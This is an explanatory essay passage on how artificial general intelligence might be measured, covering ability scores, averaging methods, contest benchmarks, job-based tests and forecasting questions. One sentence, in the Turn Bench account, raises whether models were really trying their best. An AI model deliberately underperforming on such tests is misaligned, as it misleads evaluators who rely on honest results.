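With ten tests and r = 0.5, this is 0.5/√0.55, or about 0.67, so her average predicts her score on a new test fairly well. If r is 0, the average can still be calculated, but it doesn't help predict her next score.

The usefulness of IQ therefore depends on a fact about people that may not hold for machines. In the comments on his 2011 essay with Wigmore, Goertzel gave the example of verbal analogies. People who are good at them tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved them reasonably well at the time had none.

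The psychologist Douglas Detterman had recently challenged AI researchers to give their machines IQ tests. The computer scientists David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012). They thought IQ tests would reveal more than chess or a television quiz, but pointed out that a simple program could already pass some of them. In 2003 Dowe and Pritika Sanghi had written a program of less than 1,000 lines that scored near the human average on several tests. It recognised common types of question, such as number sequences, and could do nothing else. IQ tests also rely on assumptions about the people taking them, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted tests with a mathematical basis, in the tradition of Legg and Hutter's formula.

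Language models are much less lopsided than that program. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared 591 of them on 12 tests and found a positive manifold like the one in people, which suggests that an average can predict something about a language model too. But the cause may be different from the one in people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI* that this study and another found that the abilities of many AI systems closely follow the computing power used to train them. A model trained with more computing power tends to be better at everything its training data covers, so the pattern might not hold for a machine built in another way.

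Correlations also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because they show whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another. If all 591 models scored zero on a test of remembering yesterday's conversation, that test would have no correlation with any other, and the correlations among the other tests would be the same with or without it.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

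Hendrycks and Song's large group, which includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, set out to test the abilities that ordinary AI benchmarks miss. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They choose what to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which McGrew helped develop.

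The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each broad ability into narrow ones. Most major IQ tests now follow it to some extent.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each one 10 points. They count a total of 100 as AGI. They divided each ability's points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other minds 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each.

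| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
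| Working memory | Put the made-up words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
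| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The framework describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting fixed questions, and anyone can test a system by hand with the best materials available. This makes it harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark, and the group advises testers to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on them. But two testers may reach different totals for the same system. The group accepts this and expects readers to decide whether a tester's judgments are reasonable.

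The total also depends on some debatable choices. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by 30 points, ten of which came from seeing and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 tested could do neither. Adding those senses made the system more useful, but they may not account for a third of its progress toward general intelligence. A deaf adult could lose most of the points for hearing, and nobody would conclude that she had less general intelligence.

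GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so the score cannot reflect any later progress in that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this because they wanted to compare machines with one well-educated person, not with the best specialist in every field. As a result, a system could have a considerable effect on the world without its score changing.

### The missing memory

The most striking result is the zero for storing long-term memories. A language model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but ordinary use doesn't change the model. When a new conversation begins, the model can draw only on its training and the text in the new window. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

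They worry that workarounds hide a model's weaknesses. Developers can put an entire code library into a very long context window so that the model doesn't need to remember it, or connect the model to a search engine so that it invents fewer facts. The group calls these workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computing power and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

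This is a reasonable prediction, but it is harder to defend as a scoring rule, because people use diaries too. If a system saves notes and can repeat an address the next day, a tester who judges only by results has to give it credit. The dispute over harnesses in the ARC Prize was about a similar question, and OpenAI's models did much better once they could keep their reasoning and summarise their history. Testers can find out whether such notes are as good as memory, for example by teaching a system a new procedure on Monday and seeing how well it performs on Friday, after a week of unrelated work.

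Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Newer models would presumably gain points for reasoning, since the framework counts ARC-style puzzles as reasoning, but GPT-5 was already within three points of the maximum there. Vision is still a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Google test of 544 questions that people find easy, including some that models had previously got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the test, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

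### Why the choice of average matters

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, since a system could score 90 with no long-term memory. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the problem is adding up the scores, because strength in one ability can then make up for failure in another.

Here are two invented systems, each with three abilities scored out of 100:

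| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 10 | 63 | 43 | 25 |
| 60, 60, 70 | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, (90 + 90 + 10)/3, which is about 63. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the scores, ∛(90 × 90 × 10), which is about 43. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, 3/(1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10), which is about 25. All three give the balanced system 63, but the uneven system gets a lower geometric mean and a still lower harmonic mean because its weak score has more effect on them.

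These means belong to one family. For scores s₁ to sₙ and a chosen number p, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. As p becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. For scores of 90, 90 and 10, this coherence score is about 43.

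GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 by this method, and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (Fourati starts from 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published total.) GPT-5 is still far ahead, but it no longer appears more than halfway to AGI.

There is a good argument for penalising uneven scores. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories. He still scored above average on an IQ test, but he could not live independently. The right way to average a machine's scores depends on how its work combines the abilities tested. An arithmetic mean is a fair summary if an office can give the machine the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people. But if every task needs all the abilities, a serious weakness in one affects every task, and the average should penalise it more heavily.

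Fourati's numbers are much less convincing, because they depend heavily on how the method treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. If scores run from 0 to 1, this gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, the published figure. If they run from 0 to 100, as in the paper's definition, it gives about 10. Increasing GPT-5's memory score from zero to one point out of 100 would raise the result to about 39. No tester can reliably distinguish between such tiny amounts of memory, yet they change the score more than any other difference between models could.

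The method also treats all ten abilities as essential. A deaf woman who scores zero for hearing and full marks for everything else has an arithmetic mean of 90, but her geometric mean is 25 if zeros are treated as in the published figures. A score of 25 seems a worse mistake than the one Fourati set out to correct. Lacking memory has very different consequences from lacking hearing, and no formula can calculate that difference from the ten scores alone.

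As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is closer than 58 is to the model's ARC-AGI-2 results of about 10% to 18%. But ARC-AGI-2 scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles. A year later, a program built for that contest solved 91% of the private puzzles, which does not mean it was 91% of the way to AGI.

### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, rates systems separately on performance and generality. Performance has five levels, starting with "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" systems match at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" systems the 90th and "virtuoso" systems the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. On this scale, AlphaFold, which predicts the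 shapes of proteins, was a superhuman narrow system, and the chatbots of 2023 were emerging general systems.

This helps separate two claims that people often confuse, that a machine is very good at something and that it is good at many things. But the team didn't provide a test, so someone still had to decide which tasks to include and how many of them a "general" system must do well.

Burnell and colleagues tried to fill that gap in 2026. They complain that earlier measures, including Chollet's and the ten-ability score, don't cover the full breadth of human thinking or compare machines with people carefully enough. Their own list has ten faculties:

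- Perception is taking in information from the senses.
- Generation means producing text, speech or actions.
- Attention is focusing on what matters.
- Learning covers new knowledge and skills.
- Memory is keeping track of information over time.
- Reasoning means drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing and monitoring one's own thinking.
- Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and changing approach.
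- Problem solving is finding solutions in a particular field.
- Social cognition means interpreting social situations and responding well.

The last two combine several of the others. The list resembles that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it adds metacognition, attention and social cognition as separate faculties. It treats speed separately, partly because speed depends on hardware, and it includes forgetting, the ability to remove outdated information, under memory.

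Testing has three stages. A system first does private tasks of varying difficulty and format, which an independent organisation has audited. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system beat in each of the ten faculties. They publish the results as a profile, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each, and don't combine them into a total.

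The sample should represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, whereas *Levels of AGI* compared machines with adults who had the relevant skill. A machine that translates Finnish badly could beat 99% of a general sample, because most people in it know no Finnish, and still fall well below the median translator.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median in one or more of ten faculties shows significant weaknesses. Most people would fail this standard too. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median in all ten. With no correlation, it would be one in 1,024.

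Tasks that target a single faculty can be easier to game. Burnell and colleagues want such tasks so that a poor result shows what is wrong. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, had described the same need in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's essay. Doctors can tell that a brain-injured patient plans badly, but planning uses so many processes that they struggle to say which one is damaged, and simpler tasks would help them. Michael added that simple tasks are also the easiest for narrow AI, so the simplicity that helps doctors diagnose a patient can make a task a poor test of general intelligence. Using many tasks in different formats reduces this problem, because a shortcut that works on one is less likely to work on the rest.

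Tools make it even harder to tell what a task measures. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a complete system, including its software and tools, because that is what people will use. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its skill at searching rather than its memory. The researchers have no general solution beyond giving the human comparison group the same tools.

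The framework was published as a plan for measurement, and its charts show imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how a weakness in each faculty affects a machine's work in practice. Psychologists, by contrast, have decades of evidence linking people's test results to their performance elsewhere.

### Paying people to write the tests

Good tests were scarce for five of the faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle started a contest that gave outsiders a month to design them. Burnell and Kelly's announcement listed $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

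One of the winning entries for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, published in zxsimon, is its co-designer's account of the work. In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon a plan. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It identified the mistake, wrote "I must finish what I started," and kept building.

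The battle games involve teams of creatures whose strengths and weaknesses the player has to discover. A small Qwen model found the best match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking the alternatives. When the rules then changed, it stuck with a plan that no longer worked. Some models did worse when they reasoned longer, because they theorised instead of paying attention to results.

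These examples show how a targeted test can reveal more than a score. A low score alone would not show whether a model failed to notice that the goal had changed or noticed and carried on anyway. The games also have the weakness Michael described. A programmer who knew the rules could write a short program that wins the farm games but has no real executive functions.

zxsimon is frank about the limits of the test. Only five people tried the games, and all found them easy, which is a long way from the representative sample that the framework requires. The designers had no evidence that a good player would also be good at real work. They also wondered whether the models were trying their best, since a different prompt can change the result.

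zxsimon had first considered testing metacognition with bets, on the principle that what a model does is better evidence of its confidence than what it reports. Suppose a model gains $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. If its chance of being right is p, its expected gain from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. A model that tries to maximise its winnings but answers questions on which it is right half the time is therefore overconfident, whatever percentage it states.

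There is less information about the other winners. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece promoting software tools, reports that the company Eros GenAI won a grand prize for GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats a complaint from the forum Hacker News that an AI had written another winning entry, but offers no evidence beyond the forum's opinion. Even if the complaint is true, a sound test can have a badly written description.

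Google followed this with a second contest in November 2026, alongside Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the contest offered $50,000 for simple tasks on which leading models still fail. The exam addresses a problem that Burnell and colleagues had raised, that a model may answer the same question differently each time. A model that makes random mistakes on 3% of tries will get a question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models in the exam answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly different versions. Psychologists seldom need to worry about this when they give people easy questions, because an adult who can read a clock one day can still do so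 the next.

### The argument that partial scores cannot work

All these measures assume that a system which is partly an AGI will do partly well. Goertzel and Wigmore questioned this assumption in 2011 with a hypothesis they called "tricky cognitive synergy". Goertzel had already written in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008) that judging incremental progress was much subtler than recognising the finished machine, and the 2011 essay tries to explain why.

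Suppose human-level AGI needs ten components, such as several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. Goertzel and Wigmore think the components may depend on each other so much that a system with eight of them is "dramatically impaired" and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. For example, if a system's performance is the product of the quality of its ten components, and each works at 80% of the required quality, performance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% it is about 35%, so a team could do most of the work and still have a system that performs poorly.

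The "tricky" part adds to synergy the assumption that, for any given task, somebody can build a much simpler system that does better than six of the ten components working together. Goertzel and Wigmore say this might be so because a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build, and has to be more complicated, than one that works alone. They had found this themselves with OpenCog, the successor to Novamente.

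If both assumptions are true, a partly built AGI will lose to a narrow program on every test, and anybody comparing scores will fund the wrong project. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that researchers shouldn't worry too much about getting impressive intermediate results, since a partly built AGI, like two-thirds of a brain, may not be much use. They stressed that they had proved nothing and would celebrate if someone found a good measure.

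The argument is coherent, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure. A team that is 80% of the way to AGI and a team that is completely mistaken would both have poor results, and an investor who accepted the hypothesis could not tell them apart. The argument is also weaker against tests made of many tasks. Russell Wallace replied on the AGI mailing list that a single test reveals little about generality and that a compound test of many different tasks would be better. A narrow program may win at each task, but somebody has to build all those programs, and nobody can build them in advance if the testers keep the tasks secret.

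Loosemore, who was sympathetic to the essay, suggested asking how a machine had acquired a skill. A robot that made coffee would impress him only if it had learned simpler skills first. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the final skill and have the machine reveal it in stages. Such learning would be harder to fake if the examiners chose what to teach the machine.

### The 2012 roadmap

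Despite these doubts, Goertzel soon joined 11 other researchers in proposing milestones. Their paper, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (AI Magazine, 2012), came out of a 2009 workshop. The group could not agree on one route to AGI or one test for it, so they described a landscape of human abilities and several scenarios in which a machine might develop them, including learning to play unfamiliar video games, going to preschool and school, understanding stories, and making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

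Several of these scenarios also appear in Goertzel and Wigmore's essay. Some researchers thought they tested the central problem, while others thought a narrow program could pass them. The roadmap doesn't resolve that disagreement, but using several scenarios makes the disagreement matter less. A team may game one scenario, but a system that does well in several has shown some breadth, and researchers with different theories can each start where their approach seems strongest. The roadmap's weakness is that it doesn't establish how far apart the milestones are. If a machine can play unfamiliar video games but can't make coffee, it has reached one milestone, but nobody could tell from this whether it is 20% or 80% of the way to AGI.

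### What general-purpose models changed

In 2011 narrow programs beat general ones at almost everything, so the synergy hypothesis fitted the evidence. Language models have since made it much less plausible. GPT-5 lacked an important ability, long-term memory storage, and scored 57 of the 100 points for AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' count. It was still very useful, and could write, program and solve mathematical problems better than most systems built for only one of these.

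The ARC Prize gives mixed evidence. NVIDIA reported that its small specialised system, the best entry of 2025, outperformed much larger models on ARC-AGI-2. But in ARC Prize's results for that year, the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher at a greater cost per puzzle, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better. NVIDIA's system also had an advantage that Goertzel and Wigmore might not have expected, because its builders started with a general language model and trained it further for the puzzles.

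This evidence refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, that a partly complete system loses to a simpler narrow one on any test. It also refutes the practical advice, at least as a general rule, because developers who looked for intermediate results found them and used them to improve the next model.

Language models do not refute Goertzel's hypothesis that abilities depend on each other, because they are not partly built versions of the design he had in mind. His design had ten components, built separately with limited computing power and joined together later, whereas developers train most of a language model as a single network on an enormous amount of text. His hypothesis may have been right about designs like his, and poor results from a half-finished one would still be hard to interpret.

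The evidence also doesn't show that a machine scoring 57 has come 57% of the way. Scores rose 30 points between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about a point a month. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But ten of those 43 points are for storing memories, and none of the 30 points gained were, so the past rate gives no reason to expect those ten at all. Somebody may solve the memory problem next year, or it may hold up everything else for a decade.

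Adding lasting memory to a model that is already strong in most other respects could provide a fair test of the two views. If the model improves only on memory tasks, the abilities are largely separate and adding up points is reasonable. If it suddenly also becomes much better at long projects, planning and dealing with people, Goertzel and Wigmore were right that counting the missing parts understates their importance.

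## Would everyday tasks and jobs make a better test?

Some researchers have proposed testing machines on ordinary tasks and jobs, which need many abilities at once, instead of testing each ability separately. In the 2013 MIRI essay, Luke Muehlhauser listed four tests in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty: passing a strict Turing test, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, and doing economically important jobs.

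Muehlhauser leaned toward the jobs test but expected to change his mind within 20 years. Chess had once looked like a good sign of general intelligence, and he thought that in the 1960s he might have said the same of a self-driving car. But Google got its car to work partly by mapping nearly every road in advance. The order of the four tests already looks doubtful, since language models pass university exams without a body that could pick up a cup.

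### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. J. Storrs Hall turned this into a test for the 2009 workshop that produced the AGI roadmap. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could.

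*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives rules for a coffee-making test. The robot starts at the door of a home whose owner has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The task requires vision, speech, planning and enough dexterity to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup.

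Adams and colleagues thought cheating would be extremely difficult. A team could store details of every coffee maker on the market, but it could not program the arm movements for every kitchen. The only economical method would be to build a robot that can learn, and such a robot could learn other chores too. They estimated that a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

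Success at an everyday task may not show general intelligence if a team can afford to train a system for that task. A rich company could record people making coffee in thousands of kitchens and train a robot on the recordings. The robot might then succeed in a kitchen it had never seen and still be unable to fold a shirt. A general system could also fail the task for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, such as a weak gripper or no body.

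A single trial is fairly cheap once the robot exists, but it proves little. A robot that fails in one home out of ten has a 35% chance of succeeding in ten homes in a row. Testers would need about 60 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that it fails in fewer than one home in 20.

### The robot college student

Goertzel's test requires a robot to enrol in a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. The robot would have to follow lectures, remember one term's work in the next, write essays and cooperate with classmates.

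Taking the classes is an essential part of the test. *Artificial General Intelligence* notes that language models can already pass degree-level exams without attending any classes. Their training covered much of the syllabus, so a pass shows what they know but very little about how they learn. Examiners could test the machine before and after the course. If it scored 92% before and 95% after, the course would be a poor test of learning, and they would need one with unpublished material.

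A degree takes three or four years, which is a bigger obstacle than the tuition. In 2026, the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.5% to 100% in about nine months. At that pace, developers would replace the system being tested several times before it could graduate. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a machine without hands cannot do laboratory work, and many intelligent people have no degree.

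Adams and colleagues describe a school version that avoids some of this. The machine appears as a cartoon-like figure on a big screen in a real high-school classroom. Recording equipment, or hidden helpers if the equipment isn't good enough, converts speech and gestures into symbols for it. Examiners look at its answers and how it approaches problems, survey its classmates, and may check whether its presence affects how much the other students learn. A machine could not do well on those measures by memorising the textbook. The hidden helpers are a weakness, though, because a helper who decides what a gesture means has done part of the machine's work.

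### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of people's jobs "that can be acceptably performed by machines". Unlike the coffee test, this measure gives a score to systems that are far from finished.

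In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) took his examples from an American government list that he said had more than 1,500 jobs. They included dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper, paralegal and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied that human-level AI must mean something like automating them all, since humans do all of them.

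Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs, not that employers replace anyone. As MIRI points out in a note, he chose this partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The test therefore doesn't have to wait for businesses to reorganise.

Someone still has to write and mark the exams. Dorsey, writing for the OECD, notes that the American database O*NET covers nearly 1,000 occupations. If each occupation had an exam of 20 tasks and an expert spent an hour marking each task, marking a single machine's answers would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work.

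Staneva, also writing for the OECD, favours the licensing and certification exams that many occupations already have. They describe practical tasks precisely, and the pass mark can stand in for human results where nobody has collected any. But some occupations, such as dishwashing, have no such exam. Exams also cover only part of what makes a good worker. Dorsey distinguishes what workers can do from what they will do, which depends on factors such as motivation and tolerance of stress. The test in the essay *Beyond the Turing Test* is instead whether an AI can "hold down a job", since a machine could pass a two-hour exam and still lose track of a project within days.

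A collection of narrow programs could also pass. In what Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement" approach, a team writes a separate program for each task and a simple one that chooses between them. Nilsson wanted a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, but his measure, the fraction of jobs done, gives the same score to one such system and to 1,500 unrelated machines. To prevent this, testers would have to require a single system and choose some jobs that its builders did not know about.

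### No person could do most jobs

A more basic objection is that probably no one person could pass the vocational exams for any long list of important jobs, and MIRI concedes that this makes the test a bit unfair. A machine that passed them all would already be far more versatile than any individual. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) similarly argues that the first "human-level" AI may surpass people in so many areas that "superhuman" would describe it better.

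The force of the objection depends partly on whether testers count workers or kinds of job. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 are cashiers and the other 40 each have a different job. Someone who can only work as a cashier can do 60% of the work but fewer than 3% of the kinds of job. Many real jobs need only a few weeks of training, so an adaptable person might be able to do the jobs of half of all workers and still know only a small fraction of the occupations on O*NET's list.

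Muehlhauser answered that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. An AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could acquire the skills much faster. This is a good reason to expect an AGI to pass eventually. But the test doesn't measure human-level generality, because a machine that learned exactly as well and as fast as a person would have general intelligence and still fail.

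A fairer version would test learning. Examiners could pick five jobs at random, give the machine the same training as a human beginner, and compare it on each job with beginners trained for that job. No single person would have to do all five. Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, which can include training, is similar but uses only one job.

### Metaculus's checkable conditions

Metaculus has to settle its questions, so its users had to define AGI by conditions that could be checked. They wrote two questions, each with four conditions that a single system must meet. A user named Anthony opened the weaker one in January 2020.

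| Question | Condition | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Pass a Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner silver prize | Disputed |
| Weaker | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Met |
| Weaker | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training rule hard to check |
| Weaker | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | No accepted result from a qualifying system |
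| Stronger | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | No accepted result |
| Stronger | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | No accepted result |
| Stronger | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Met |
| Stronger | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

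A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes some common sense to interpret, such as "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too small." The reader has to work out that "it" is the box.

In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four weaker conditions because it was the only one with an opponent. GPT-4.5 has since beaten real people in five-minute tests, but most interrogators were ordinary participants making small talk. The Loebner contest ended in 2019, so someone has to decide which other test is equivalent.

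The video game may be an even more awkward condition. On a prediction market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Specialised programs had beaten the game years earlier, but the companies with the best general models have little commercial reason to have one learn a 1984 video game under Metaculus's rules.

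Any test that requires a system to meet every condition, called a conjunction, has this problem. If machines meet three conditions in 2019, 2023 and 2025 and the last in 2032, the answer is "no" until 2032. Meeting every condition is also less likely than meeting any one of them. If four independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met by a certain date, the chance that all four will be met by then is only 41%.

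A badly made condition can also fail a system that has the ability being tested. An early wording of the stronger question required at least 75% in every subject of Hendrycks's exam as well as the 90% average. If 30% of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a machine that knew the subject perfectly would score 70% and fail. The copy of the question that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored in March 2026 requires only the average.

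Forecasters' estimates have moved in different ways:

| Date of estimate | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The October figures come from the page for Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The March figure comes from Longterm Wiki, and the July figures come from Metaculus. The latest figure is from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

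Between October and July, the estimate for the stronger question moved more than two and a half years closer, while the estimate for the weaker one moved by six weeks. Although a date only two years away has less room to move, such a small change during months of very fast progress suggests that forecasters were waiting more for someone to stage and accept a demonstration than for machines to become capable of it. In July, the range for the weaker question ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

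People disagree about whether the conditions are too strict or too loose. *Forecasting AGI* argues that a system may not need robotic skills to transform the world, which would make the Ferrari task unnecessary. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous* argues that a developer could fine-tune a model such as GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would meet the requirement to be one system without being general. Both criticisms can be right, because a list of specific tasks can exclude a general machine that lacks one skill and admit a narrow one trained on every task.

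Anthony left a way around some of these problems by allowing the weaker question to be settled without a public demonstration. A developer can credibly state that its system could meet the conditions, or Anthony and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. This makes it less likely that an untried video game will delay the answer for years, but it brings back the opinions that the conditions were meant to replace.

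### Paid work as a benchmark

Economists have usually estimated how much work AI could do without testing it on that work. A Brookings (2025) overview describes these "exposure" measures, in which experts, online workers or language models read descriptions of a job's tasks and judge whether a machine could do them. Computer scientists instead have AI attempt the tasks, and two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 used real paid work.

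OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

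The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and game development. Half took a person more than 11 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The systems tested are now more than a year old, so that figure doesn't show what the models of December 2026 can do.

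The comparison is still useful because the two benchmarks tested models of the same generation within about a month of each other. The models looked almost as good as professionals on GDPval and almost useless on the other. In GDPval, the model gets clear instructions and all the files it needs, and the task is usually to produce a document. The benchmark leaves out mainly physical jobs, and the model doesn't have to ask a client what they meant. A freelance project has more parts that can go wrong. A system that gets each part right 83% of the time would complete ten independent parts without a mistake only 16% of the time.

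Neither result measures the fraction of jobs that machines can do, which is what Nilsson wanted. A score of 83% on GDPval means graders liked the machine's work at least as much as an expert's in 83% of comparisons, but a job consists of many such tasks plus the work of deciding what to do next. GDPval is probably the better guide to which documents an office can have a machine write, while the Remote Labor Index is probably better for judging whether a client still needs a freelancer.

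Reliability matters in both cases, and models can lack it even on easy questions. In Humanity's First Exam, the best models did noticeably worse when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show how a model performs at its best and hide how it performs at its worst. Employers often care more about the worst. A clerk who can be relied on to read a clock or count boxes correctly only on most days needs someone to check the work, and the checking can cost more than the clerk saves.

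### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. This is close to Nilsson's test, but the definition doesn't include a list of jobs, an exam or an examiner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses a similar definition and notes that experts' forecasts can shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how a question frames the same definition.

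This vagueness became a commercial problem because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology covered only systems short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. The board could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by applying a term that nobody had defined precisely.

The companies reportedly agreed in 2023 to replace the word with a $100 billion threshold, but that threshold is not very clear either. Second-hand accounts of it differ. *Forecasting AGI* describes a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, while Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* says revenue. A company that takes in $100 billion and spends $110 billion would meet the revenue threshold while losing $10 billion. The words "can generate" are also a problem, because the parties might have to agree on a sales forecast.

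Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. *Forecasting AGI* points out that an AGI might exist before it earned the profits, since it could be very expensive to run. A narrow product could earn them if enough people bought it.

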